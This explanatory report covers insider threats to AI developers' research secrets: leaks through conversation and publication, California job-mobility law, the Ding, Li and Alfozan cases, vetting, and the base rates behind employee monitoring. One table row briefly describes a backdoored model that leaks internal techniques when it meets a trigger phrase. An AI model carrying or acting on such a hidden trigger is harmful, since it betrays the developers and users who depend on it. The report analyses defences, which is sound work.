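A researcher who can't copy a file can still remember what was in it, and many algorithmic insights are short enough to explain in one conversation. Protecting these insights depends on what staff say, what they publish and what they take to their next job, and a developer has much less control over these than over its servers.

### Why controls on files miss ideas

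Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: how complex it is, how many people need it, where it exists, and whether outsiders can detect it in the finished product. A custom training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to take without copying files, while a tuning trick may take only a few sentences to explain. They found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a developer's best ideas may be easy to steal.

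The table lists the six attacks that RAND added for insights, each with a measure from RAND's security levels that should help against it.

| Attack | Example | Measure | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | A stranger steers a friendly conversation toward training methods | Security awareness training | 2 |
| Former employees | A rival questions someone who has just left | Structured exit procedures | 2 |
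| Poisoned training data | A tampered model leaks internal techniques when it meets a trigger phrase | Control over which research documents go into training | 2 |
| External surveillance | Someone photographs a whiteboard through a window | Blocking the view through windows | 3 |
| Internal surveillance | A hidden microphone records a research meeting | Searching for unknown connected devices | 4 |
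| Shoulder surfing | A passenger reads a researcher's laptop on a train | Privacy filters on screens | 4 |

RAND's experts consistently named human sources as their top concern. Besides recruited and planted staff, they emphasized employees who reveal something by accident in casual conversation or a conference talk.

The experts judged that even the amateurs in RAND's lowest class could feasibly get information from former employees, trick staff into giving access, or exploit exposed credentials, badly configured systems and tampered software components. These attacks mostly succeed because of the defender's mistakes, so the attacker doesn't need much skill.

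RAND combined experts' yes-or-no judgments into a five-point score, so a high score means that many of them thought an attack feasible. The score doesn't measure how often anyone tries the attack or how much a developer loses. Three of the 20 participants specialized in human intelligence, which means getting secrets from people.

The experts disagreed about physical surveillance. Some with backgrounds in cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and similar measures were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against states. The second view has some historical support. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and the Americans didn't find it until 1952. But if researchers discuss the same work in a bar, a spy can overhear it without a hidden microphone.

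### Conferences, parties and job interviews

Researchers presenting posters at conferences hope for good questions. An intelligence officer can take advantage of this through elicitation, which means drawing information out of people who don't realize anyone is collecting it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers may not know which details their employer considers secret, especially when the published and secret work are closely related.

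Even one-word answers can be valuable to a rival. Suppose the rival is choosing between eight ways of training a model, only one of which works. Testing all eight, at $400,000 each, would cost $3.2 million. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question can rule out half of the remaining options, so three honest answers would identify the right one. A researcher who gave those answers might feel that they had revealed nothing, particularly if three different people asked.

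Social life in the San Francisco Bay Area leads to many more of these conversations. Researchers at rival companies often studied or worked together, and some are housemates or couples. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that people at AI labs talked about their work at San Francisco parties. This is one person's impression, and he was arguing for much stricter security, but experts at RAND's workshop also said important ideas could leak at parties.

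Aschenbrenner's departure shows how unclear the rules can be. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers to get their comments, after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal practice at the company. Asking outsiders to comment on a draft is normal in academic research, so a company that doesn't want its staff to do this has to tell them clearly.

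Job interviews can leak information in both directions. A candidate who wants to impress may describe the hardest problem they solved at their current employer, and an interviewer trying to attract a strong candidate may describe an unannounced project. A foreign intelligence service may also invent a job to make contact with someone. In October 2023 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, estimated that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in the UK through professional networking sites. These approaches can begin with an offer of consulting work or a request for a short report.

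A developer can give each project a short list of topics that nobody should discuss outside it, with examples of harmless answers, because a general instruction to be careful doesn't help much. Researchers should refuse to discuss a whole topic, such as how the company cleans its data, because answering every question except one reveals which detail is sensitive. Interviewers can ask candidates to solve a new problem rather than describe their past work. These measures cost little money, but researchers lose some of the conversations that give them new ideas.

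### Papers and posts

A company can control publication more easily than conversation because it can review a paper before anyone outside reads it. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has made its reviews considerably stricter. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and required researchers to persuade more staff members before publishing. One researcher told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now.

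The purpose was partly commercial. Some of the paper's sources said DeepMind was also reluctant to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than their competitors. A reviewer who protects both secrets and reputation may block papers that wouldn't help a rival, depriving outside researchers of useful results.

DeepMind's six-month embargo seems a reasonable compromise for methods that lose their value quickly, because the company gets a head start and the author still gets public credit. But six months is a long time in this field, and if a rival publishes first, the author may lose the credit. This gives ambitious researchers a reason to push for early release or move to a company with looser rules.

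Review has to cover more than papers. Outsiders can sometimes infer part of a model's design from its benchmark results or response speed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include marketing material among the places where insights can appear. A job advertisement for five specialists in an obscure technique reveals what the company is working on. Each item may look harmless to the person who approves it, so someone needs to consider them together.

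### What people may take to their next job

Experienced researchers who move to a rival take much of what they know with them, and in California their old employer can do little about it. Since 1872, state law has voided almost every contract that stops someone from working in a lawful profession, so an engineer can leave one AI developer and join its closest competitor days later. The main exception is for people who sell a business. In 2008 the California Supreme Court refused to add an exception for narrow restrictions, and since 2024 the ban has also covered agreements signed in other states.

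The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers spread good ideas as they changed jobs. In a 2006 study, Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found that computer workers changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. They found similarly high rates elsewhere in the state, which is consistent with the law being the cause, but other features of California could also explain them.

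AI developers have benefited a lot from this mobility. All eight people who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by 2023, several of them to start AI companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, including Tom Brown, who was first author on the GPT-3 paper. The founders could lawfully use their years of experience training large language models to build a competitor.

Trade-secret law limits what a departing employee may use. Under federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. Employees may use their general skills, anything public and anything they work out independently afterwards. They may not disclose or use a former employer's trade secrets without permission. Courts have found against people who relied on memory as well as people who copied files.

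An engineer who spent a year finding good settings for a new training method may use what she learned about designing experiments at her next job, but she may not bring the table of final settings or rewrite it from memory. Her knowledge of which approaches failed is harder to classify. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most states' trade secret laws, counts expensive proof that a process won't work as something a company can protect. But she can hardly forget what failed, and it would be hard to prove that she skipped an experiment because of what she learned at her old job.

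Some American courts have let employers stop an employee from taking a new job that would inevitably lead them to use the employer's secrets. A California appeals court rejected that approach in 2002. Employers in California need evidence of actual or threatened misuse, and an employee who takes only remembered ideas rarely leaves any. Copying files is much easier to prove, and both of the best-known cases at American AI developers involve copied files.

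Other places allow developers to delay a researcher's move to a competitor. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used non-compete agreements for some of its staff in Britain, lasting up to a year with pay. The delay works somewhat like an egress limit, but for what the researcher remembers. After a year of typical progress, knowledge of the old methods is worth far less. But the company pays a year's salary for no work, and the researcher loses a year in a field that changes quickly.

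### Linwei Ding and Google's chip designs

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software that helps chips in its data centers run AI programs efficiently, and his job gave him legitimate access to confidential material. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he uploaded documents to a personal cloud account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. It also alleges that within a month of his first upload, the head of a Chinese startup was emailing him about a job as its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023, according to the indictment, Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing AI supercomputers.

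The documents covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The government counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports more than 2,000 pages, which may cover only the documents that contained trade secrets. At trial, the prosecution relied on 105 of the documents.

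Google had many of the defenses that security experts recommend, including two-factor login, checks on every device that connected to its network, logs of file transfers and software meant to detect data leaving the company. Ding copied the text of documents into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. A Google security manager testified that this removed the information identifying Google as the author (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). A control that relies on a document's labels can't detect the same text in a new file that lacks those labels.

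He also worked slowly, taking 1,255 documents over nearly a year. That is about 25 a week, which might not look unusual for an engineer who reads documentation every day. Limiting the amount of data wouldn't have helped much either. At 5 kilobytes a page, 14,000 pages of plain text take up 70 megabytes, which would get through even RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour in just over a week. Blocking work laptops from sending files to personal cloud accounts would have been more useful, at least against this method.

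Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he didn't mention the earlier uploads. On December 29, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then locked his laptop, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads, more than 19 months after they began.

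The evidence was already in Google's logs when investigators first questioned Ding on December 8. If they had searched his history then, they would have found it three weeks sooner. The delay mattered because, according to the Justice Department, Ding downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He sent his resignation on December 26, so the download must have come after the interview.

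Google's building records were also misleading. Security cameras showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days when Ding was in China. The employee did this at Ding's request and was his former intern, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). This may have seemed a small favor in a trusting workplace, but it made the badge records useless for finding out where Ding was.

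Ding's lawyers argued that the documents weren't trade secrets because Google hadn't protected them properly. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), more than 160,000 people could open many of them, some had no confidentiality notice, and nobody seemed to understand the labeling system. Prosecutors had alleged that Google restricted the secrets to staff who needed them. The jury evidently thought Google had done enough, but opening documents to everyone can weaken a company's legal protection as well as its security.

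In January 2026 the jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions on August 20 and upheld the other seven. Most of the evidence about the Chinese government came from late 2023, months after the uploads. Chhabria concluded that by then Ding had developed only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

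The courts have established that Ding, an ambitious employee, stole documents from Google, but nobody has proved that a state directed the theft. His lawyers say he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. According to the ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That should not reassure Google, because the theft still went undetected for a long time.

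On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding $2,500, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, or $25,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding has appealed, and in October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

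For someone who expects to found a valuable company, the possible rewards may outweigh a sentence of this length. An earlier Google case provides little more deterrence. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer, left Google's self-driving car project and later worked for Uber. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison in 2020 for stealing a trade secret, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of his sentence.

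### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in federal court in California. Li had worked on Grok, xAI's chatbot. The company alleged that he sold about $7 million of its stock, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files to his own storage shortly before he resigned in July. It said that at a meeting in August he admitted taking files, and that it later found more material on his devices.

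Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary order in September that barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor. California's ban on non-competes didn't prevent the order, because xAI had offered evidence that he had taken files. Without that evidence, the company could not have stopped him from leaving with whatever he remembered.

xAI then sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had recruited Li and others to get at xAI's secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because xAI hadn't alleged enough to show wrongdoing by OpenAI, though she allowed xAI to revise it. No court had by then decided whether Li stole trade secrets. The ruling shows how hard it is to prove that a new employer wanted or used what a recruit brought along, even when the old employer has records of copying.

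### How long an idea stays secret

Some people doubt that this effort is worthwhile, because rivals soon have the same ideas. There is good evidence that discoveries often happen more than once. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. AI researchers at different companies read the same papers and work on similar problems, so duplication should be even more common among them.

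Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a recent example. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to keep a competitive advantage. DeepSeek previewed a similar model two months later and published its method in January 2025. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

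But o1's method was hard to keep secret because anyone who used the model could see that longer reasoning gave better answers, so rivals knew which direction to explore. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, which would make DeepSeek's discovery less independent. A better way of cleaning training data might leave no such clue in the finished model. In cryptography, IBM researchers knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method for attacking ciphers, and kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. Academic researchers didn't publish it until 1990.

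Observers are also more likely to notice a secret if someone else rediscovers it, which makes rediscovery seem more certain than it is. Some apparent rediscoveries are probably leaks. If two companies adopt the same trick within months of each other, their researchers may have had the same idea independently, or one of them may have changed jobs or talked about it at a party. Fast copying in an industry with weak secrecy is therefore poor evidence of how long a well-kept secret would last.

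It also matters which rival makes the discovery. Suppose five companies are working independently on a problem, and each has the same small chance of solving it in any month, so that each would take 30 months on average. The first solution will come after six months on average, but any particular company will still take an average of 30 months to find the answer itself. Secrecy still works against the other four unless the first company publishes or leaks. A developer mainly worried about one government's laboratories should consider how long those laboratories would take.

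Even a few months of secrecy can matter a lot if new techniques keep arriving. If secrecy delays each technique by six months, a rival that relies on copying stays six months behind. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, that rival needs 2^(6/8), or about 1.7 times, as much as the leader. A training run that costs the leader $1 billion would cost the rival about $1.7 billion. The rival's own discoveries and any early leaks would narrow the gap.

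The rediscovery argument is therefore strongest for ideas that customers can see in a product, and a developer gains little by guarding those for long after release. The argument is much weaker for hidden training methods and records of what failed. Developers can let staff discuss the visible ideas freely, which also makes it easier to ask them not to discuss the rest.

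## Hiring, vetting and monitoring of researchers

Rules about what staff may say, publish or take with them protect a company only if most staff follow them. A developer therefore also needs to hire trustworthy people and notice if one of them stops being trustworthy. Research groups have traditionally relied on trust for both.

### How trust among colleagues works

AI researchers often get jobs through people who know their work. A manager reads a candidate's papers, calls a former supervisor and may already have met the candidate at a conference. This is a good way to find talent, and its speed matters when the candidate has other offers. OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in little more than a year, which meant adding about 35 people a week, not counting replacements for those who left. Spending ten hours vetting each of them would require about nine full-time security staff.

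A supervisor who praises a former student's experiments probably knows little about the student's debts or business interests. Once hired, the student also benefits from the trust colleagues give everyone in the building. People hold doors for whoever is behind them, and few will ask someone they recognize why they are on another floor. The former intern who scanned Linwei Ding's badge at Google did him this kind of favor.

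Colleagues are also reluctant to report each other. In a 2003 study by Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies, US government staff and contractors said they would report clear security threats but were much less willing to report a coworker's drinking, money trouble or odd behavior. They saw these as private and feared ruining a career over nothing. Knowing what to report is even harder in a research group, because working late and reading other teams' results can be signs of enthusiasm.

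A vague report can still be useful. Ana Montes was already spying for Cuba when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency as an analyst. In 1996 a colleague told a security officer that she might be working for Cuba. The officer interviewed her, found nothing and dropped the matter. Four years later he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, remembered the interview and pointed investigators to her.

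### What vetting adds, and why commercial checks are weak against states

Vetting means checking who an applicant is, whether their account of their past is true, and what might expose them to pressure. An ordinary company pays a screening firm to do some of this. The firm checks the applicant's identity against databases, searches court records, and confirms degrees and past jobs, usually within days. These checks can catch an invented doctorate or a fraud conviction.

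Background checks are much less likely to catch someone who works for a capable state. An intelligence service can choose a real researcher with a real degree and no criminal record, so the screening firm will find nothing wrong. Records in other countries may be hard to search or under that state's control. The firm also cannot see intelligence agencies' files, which may hold the only record of a suspicious contact.

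Vetting for a US government clearance goes further. Applicants for the higher levels list their homes, jobs and foreign contacts over many years and disclose their finances. Investigators interview people who know them and check government records. This has often taken more than six months, which is a long time for a researcher to wait. A company also can't request a clearance just to protect its own trade secrets.

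Commercial background checks can miss even a crude deception. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a security-training company, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. The applicant had used a stolen American identity and an altered photograph. He passed four video interviews, and he cleared the background check because the identity's real owner had a clean record. KnowBe4 found out when its monitoring detected his new work laptop loading malware. He had not yet received access to anything important.

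Anthropic has also been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", according to a filing it made with the US securities regulator before listing its shares in November 2026 (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The company expected this to continue. The filing doesn't establish that a state sent the applicants, and some may have wanted only a salary. A company preparing to sell shares has a legal reason to list every risk it can think of, but Anthropic described these applications as something that had already happened. Meeting candidates in person and checking their documents at the same time would stop many impostors, though it would require some travel.

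Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they join, which a check at hiring can't detect. A 2013 study of 120 insider cases by Britain's CPNI found that 76% of the insiders had acted on their own initiative, while only 6% had joined in order to do harm. Planted agents are probably the hardest to catch, so the 6% figure may be too low. Still, many insiders seem to have had no plan to betray their employer when they applied, which is a good reason to repeat checks on people with sensitive access, as laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens do.

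### The recording device at OpenAI

On October 13, 2026, a US court unsealed a criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the complaint. Around September 30, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was hidden in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier.

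Prosecutors allege that this was Alfozan. They say security cameras showed him near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, he went into the room on October 5, after OpenAI had found the recorder, and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, OpenAI security staff opened a bag left unattended in another room and found his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says the October 5 footage shows him planting the device, but that doesn't fit the Justice Department's dates.

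The complaint also alleges that between August 17 and September 16, Alfozan used an internal productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, and about where executives and outside partners met. One question was "can you list today's meeting in this room". According to another court filing, reported by AsiaOne, he used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to find out which of the company's officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Prosecutors say that in late September someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife, which shared identifying details with his own account, to ask about building and hiding a recorder.

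Investigators later said they had found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September. They say many of these recordings include discussion of possible trade secrets. *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (Focal News, 2026) adds that at least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government, and that he had AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content. If the dates are right, most of the recordings can't have come from a device installed on September 28, so someone had been recording in some other way for weeks before OpenAI noticed. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) also reports an allegation that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

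Prosecutors have described many links between Alfozan and Saudi Arabia. They say a member of the royal family tried to recruit him for a new AI venture there, and that he exchanged messages with staff of the Saudi communications ministry. He allegedly planned to fly to Riyadh with his family on October 12 on a one-way ticket, but the FBI arrested him three days earlier. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that his wife and infant son left without him, on tickets that a Saudi military official had bought. His lawyer called the ticket "prepaid" and the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

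These links would also fit an engineer who was discussing a well-paid job at home, so they don't prove that Saudi Arabia directed anything. Alfozan faces one charge, using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI, which fired him, said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

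No jury has heard the evidence against Alfozan. On October 19 Magistrate Judge Alex Tse changed his mind about the flight risk, finding a "significant" risk that Alfozan wouldn't appear in court, and ordered him held without bail, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay whatever bail the court set, which Tse compared to a blank check.

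On November 24 Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half and three longtime friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He has to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. Tse said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

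The defense argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence for the theory that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The next day they asked the court to revoke his release, and it scheduled a hearing for December 3. Jury selection is due to begin on January 20, 2027.

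OpenAI's restrictions on access to code and weights could not have stopped the recorder in the room from picking up a conversation, whoever planted it. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers want tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. At OpenAI, those controls would have to cover rooms and calendars as well as files. The company could require a badge with the right permission to enter an executive meeting room, and could block its staff assistant from listing other people's meetings. Both measures would be a minor nuisance to honest staff.

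The alleged questions to the productivity tool would have been hard to recognize as a warning at the time, because new employees and people organizing visits also ask where meetings are. The questions look suspicious now because investigators know about the discovery behind the television.

### Closed areas and internal-risk teams

Large developers have begun to rely less on trust. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported on how the biggest technology companies were responding to foreign espionage. According to Constantin's summary, OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". It also keeps private meeting rooms apart from public ones, with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has its own building in Menlo Park, which other staff can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

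Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. The company told a newspaper that it vets personnel strictly and monitors for insider risk. It also has a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

Former intelligence officers know how foreign intelligence services approach people and may recognize the early stages of recruitment. But they come from organizations where staff accept intrusive checks as a condition of the job. A researcher hired from a university hasn't agreed to such checks, and may stop confiding in the security team if a conversation about a strange email turns into questions about their own loyalty.

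Closed areas are simpler because they make it obvious when someone is in the wrong place, so colleagues don't have to decide whether a familiar face belongs there. But they also keep out researchers from other teams who might have brought useful ideas, and they offer little protection against employees who work inside them, which at Meta means everyone in the lab.

The newspaper's report shows that the companies are spending money and hiring experienced people, but a test of the defenses would be better evidence of whether they work. In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security. That was more than a year before its staff found the recorder. It isn't clear whether the turnstiles and separate meeting areas were in place by then.

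### How open access spoils the alarms

Behavioral monitoring is difficult even with good software because it has to pick out a few thieves from a very large number of honest people. A hypothetical company has 3,000 staff, three of whom are thieves. Over a year, its software flags 90% of the thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, it flags 2.7 thieves and about 30 honest people, so only about 8% of the people it flags are thieves.

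Now suppose that staff at this company habitually browse other teams' work. The software looks for people who open files they don't normally need, but many honest employees do that every week, so the share of honest employees it wrongly flags rises to 10%. It still flags 2.7 thieves on average, but it also flags about 300 honest people, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged people is a thief.

| | Staff mostly keep to their own projects | Staff browse other teams' work |
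|---|---|---|
| Honest people flagged | 1% | 10% |
| Thieves flagged, on average | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Honest people flagged, on average | 30 | 300 |
| Share of flagged people who are thieves | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Time to review everyone flagged, at 20 hours each | About 650 hours | About 6,050 hours |

One investigator could review everyone flagged at the first company in about four months, but would need almost three years to review one year's alarms at the second. In practice, the reviews would become hasty, and the team would start closing cases with a note that the person was probably just curious.

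The security team could make the software less sensitive, but then it would miss more thieves. Suppose the software gives everyone a suspicion score, and the scores of thieves and of honest staff follow bell curves of the same width. At the company where people browse, if the team raised the threshold until only 1% of honest staff exceeded it, the share of thieves flagged would fall from 90% to about 59%, so the open habit would cause the company to miss roughly one more of its three thieves.

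A second check helps, such as asking a flagged person's manager whether a current task explains the activity. If this clears 90% of the honest people and 10% of the thieves, then about 45% of those still under suspicion at the first company are thieves, enough to justify a careful investigation of each. At the second company the figure is 7.5%, slightly lower than the first company's figure before the second check. The check also has to be independent of the software, but a thief with a legitimate reason to open the files will satisfy both.

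The percentages are invented, and outsiders don't know the real ones at any AI developer. A careful thief would try to look normal, as Ding did by taking about 25 documents a week, so 90% detection is generous. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact figures. When everyone may read everything, a thief can reach more and is harder to tell apart from colleagues. Restricting access makes monitoring work better, because trying to open another team's files is then unusual. It would make sense to restrict access before buying more monitoring software.

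Even at the first company, 11 of every 12 flagged people have done nothing wrong. Investigators should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look at the records quietly, and should tell a manager only if they need the manager to explain it.

### Whether vetting can predict betrayal

Because spies are rare, most of the people who fail a vetting test can be innocent, even if the test is fairly accurate. In 2003 the US National Research Council published a review of polygraph tests, which measure breathing, sweating and pulse while a person answers questions. It included an example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten, about 1,600 people would fail, nearly all of them innocent. If they set it so that only about 40 people failed, eight of the ten spies would pass. The example assumed a more accurate test than the evidence supported, according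 to the review.

Spies have passed polygraph tests. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985, passed two, in 1986 and 1991. He was also spending far more than his salary, and a check of his finances should have revealed this much sooner. A 1988 US law bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen applicants, so AI developers mostly can't use them.

Background investigations look for debts, addiction, grievances and undeclared foreign contacts, partly because these turn up in the histories of people who betrayed their employers. Many honest people have them too. Studies of convicted spies can show that money trouble was common among them, but not how many people with money trouble never stole anything. It's therefore reasonable to doubt that vetting can predict who will betray a company. Vetting can more reliably confirm that applicants are who they claim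 to be, and it gives the security team a chance to help someone with debts before a foreign intelligence service offers them money.

Screening by nationality is a poor way to identify insider threats. Suppose 600 of the invented company's 3,000 staff come from countries that worry its security team, and two of the three thieves are among them. Excluding all 600 would remove two thieves and 598 honest people, and leave the third thief in place. A state that knew about the rule could recruit someone with a different passport. Suspicion based on nationality may also drive away foreign-born scientists the company needs.

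Citizenship is also a poor guide to a person's ties. 凤凰网's *美法官裁定OpenAI窃听案嫌犯阿尔福赞存在潜逃风险不得保释* (2026) reports that Alfozan's lawyer told the court his client was a permanent US resident, weeks away from becoming a citizen. US export rules, which restrict sharing some technologies with foreigners, treat permanent residents much like citizens, so a company that relied on those rules to decide whom to check would have treated him as an American. Bot Mutiny, citing CNBC, reports that he was also a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said publicly how it vetted him or whether it knew about this role, but a rule requiring everyone to declare outside positions would have raised the subject without asking where anyone was born.

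American employers generally may not refuse someone a job because of their national origin, or treat most permanent residents worse than citizens. There are exceptions, such as when a law or government contract requires citizenship, but a company's own worry about spies isn't one of them. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle claims that it had demanded extra documents from permanent residents while checking that it complied with export rules. A private company would therefore find it hard to adopt the citizenship rule at RAND's top security level unless the government required it.

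Privacy law limits how AI developers can vet and monitor researchers. In the United States, a company that pays a screening firm needs the applicant's written permission, and it has to show the applicant the report before rejecting them because of it. California bars most employers from asking about convictions before making a conditional offer, and it lets residents who work for large companies ask what personal data their employer holds on them. European rules are stricter. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favor of a Romanian engineer whose employer had read private messages he sent at work, partly because the company hadn't told him in advance how far its monitoring went.

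Little of this stops a developer from logging who opens its most valuable files, as long as it tells staff. Reading private messages or tracking travel is much harder to justify for 3,000 people than for the 50 who work directly with the model weights. A developer that keeps that group small can check its members thoroughly, explain to each what it collects and why, and leave most other researchers alone.

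## How developers weigh speed against security

Many of the measures that would protect a developer from its own insiders are well known, and some are inexpensive. Companies still put them off because new controls take up engineers' time and slow research while rivals keep working. Companies also have less incentive to prevent theft than the public does, because most of the harm from a stolen dangerous model could fall on people outside the company.

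### Who bears the cost of a theft

Suppose a security control costs a company C, mostly through delay, and lowers the probability of a theft in the coming year by d. If a theft would cost the company L, the control pays for itself when

d × L > C

The harm to everyone else, H, doesn't appear in this calculation. Economists call such harm an externality. Counting everybody's losses, the control is worthwhile when

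d × (L + H) > C

In the invented example below, a theft would cost the company $2 billion and other people $8 billion.

| Control | Cost to the company | Fall in the yearly risk of theft | Expected loss the company avoids | Expected loss everyone avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions that expire | $5 million | 1 percentage point | $20 million | $100 million |
| Separate compartments for projects | $100 million | 3 percentage points | $60 million | $300 million |
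| Moving all research to guarded sites | $600 million | 4 percentage points | $80 million | $400 million |

The company would make permissions expire without outside pressure. It would refuse to move to guarded sites, and the public would have no reason to object, because the move would cost more than it saved anyone. The problem is the compartments, which would prevent three times as much harm as they cost but lose the company $40 million.

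A law could change this. If the company had to pay for a quarter of the harm to others, its own loss from a theft would rise to $4 billion, and the compartments would save it $120 million. Governments could also reward security. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, suggested offering companies cheaper power or exemptions from building rules once they reach a certain level of protection. In the example, any reward worth more than $40 million would be enough.

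Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose $80 million of the $100 million cost comes from customers who switch to a rival during the delay. A developer that builds compartments alone bears the full cost. If every developer had to build them at the same time, few customers would switch, the cost to each would fall to about $20 million, and all of them would be better off.

The least certain number is d. A company that has never noticed a theft may conclude that the risk is low, although a skilled thief would go unnoticed. If managers believed the risk was a tenth of its true size, even the expiring permissions would seem to save only $2 million, and they would reject a control that was in their own interest.

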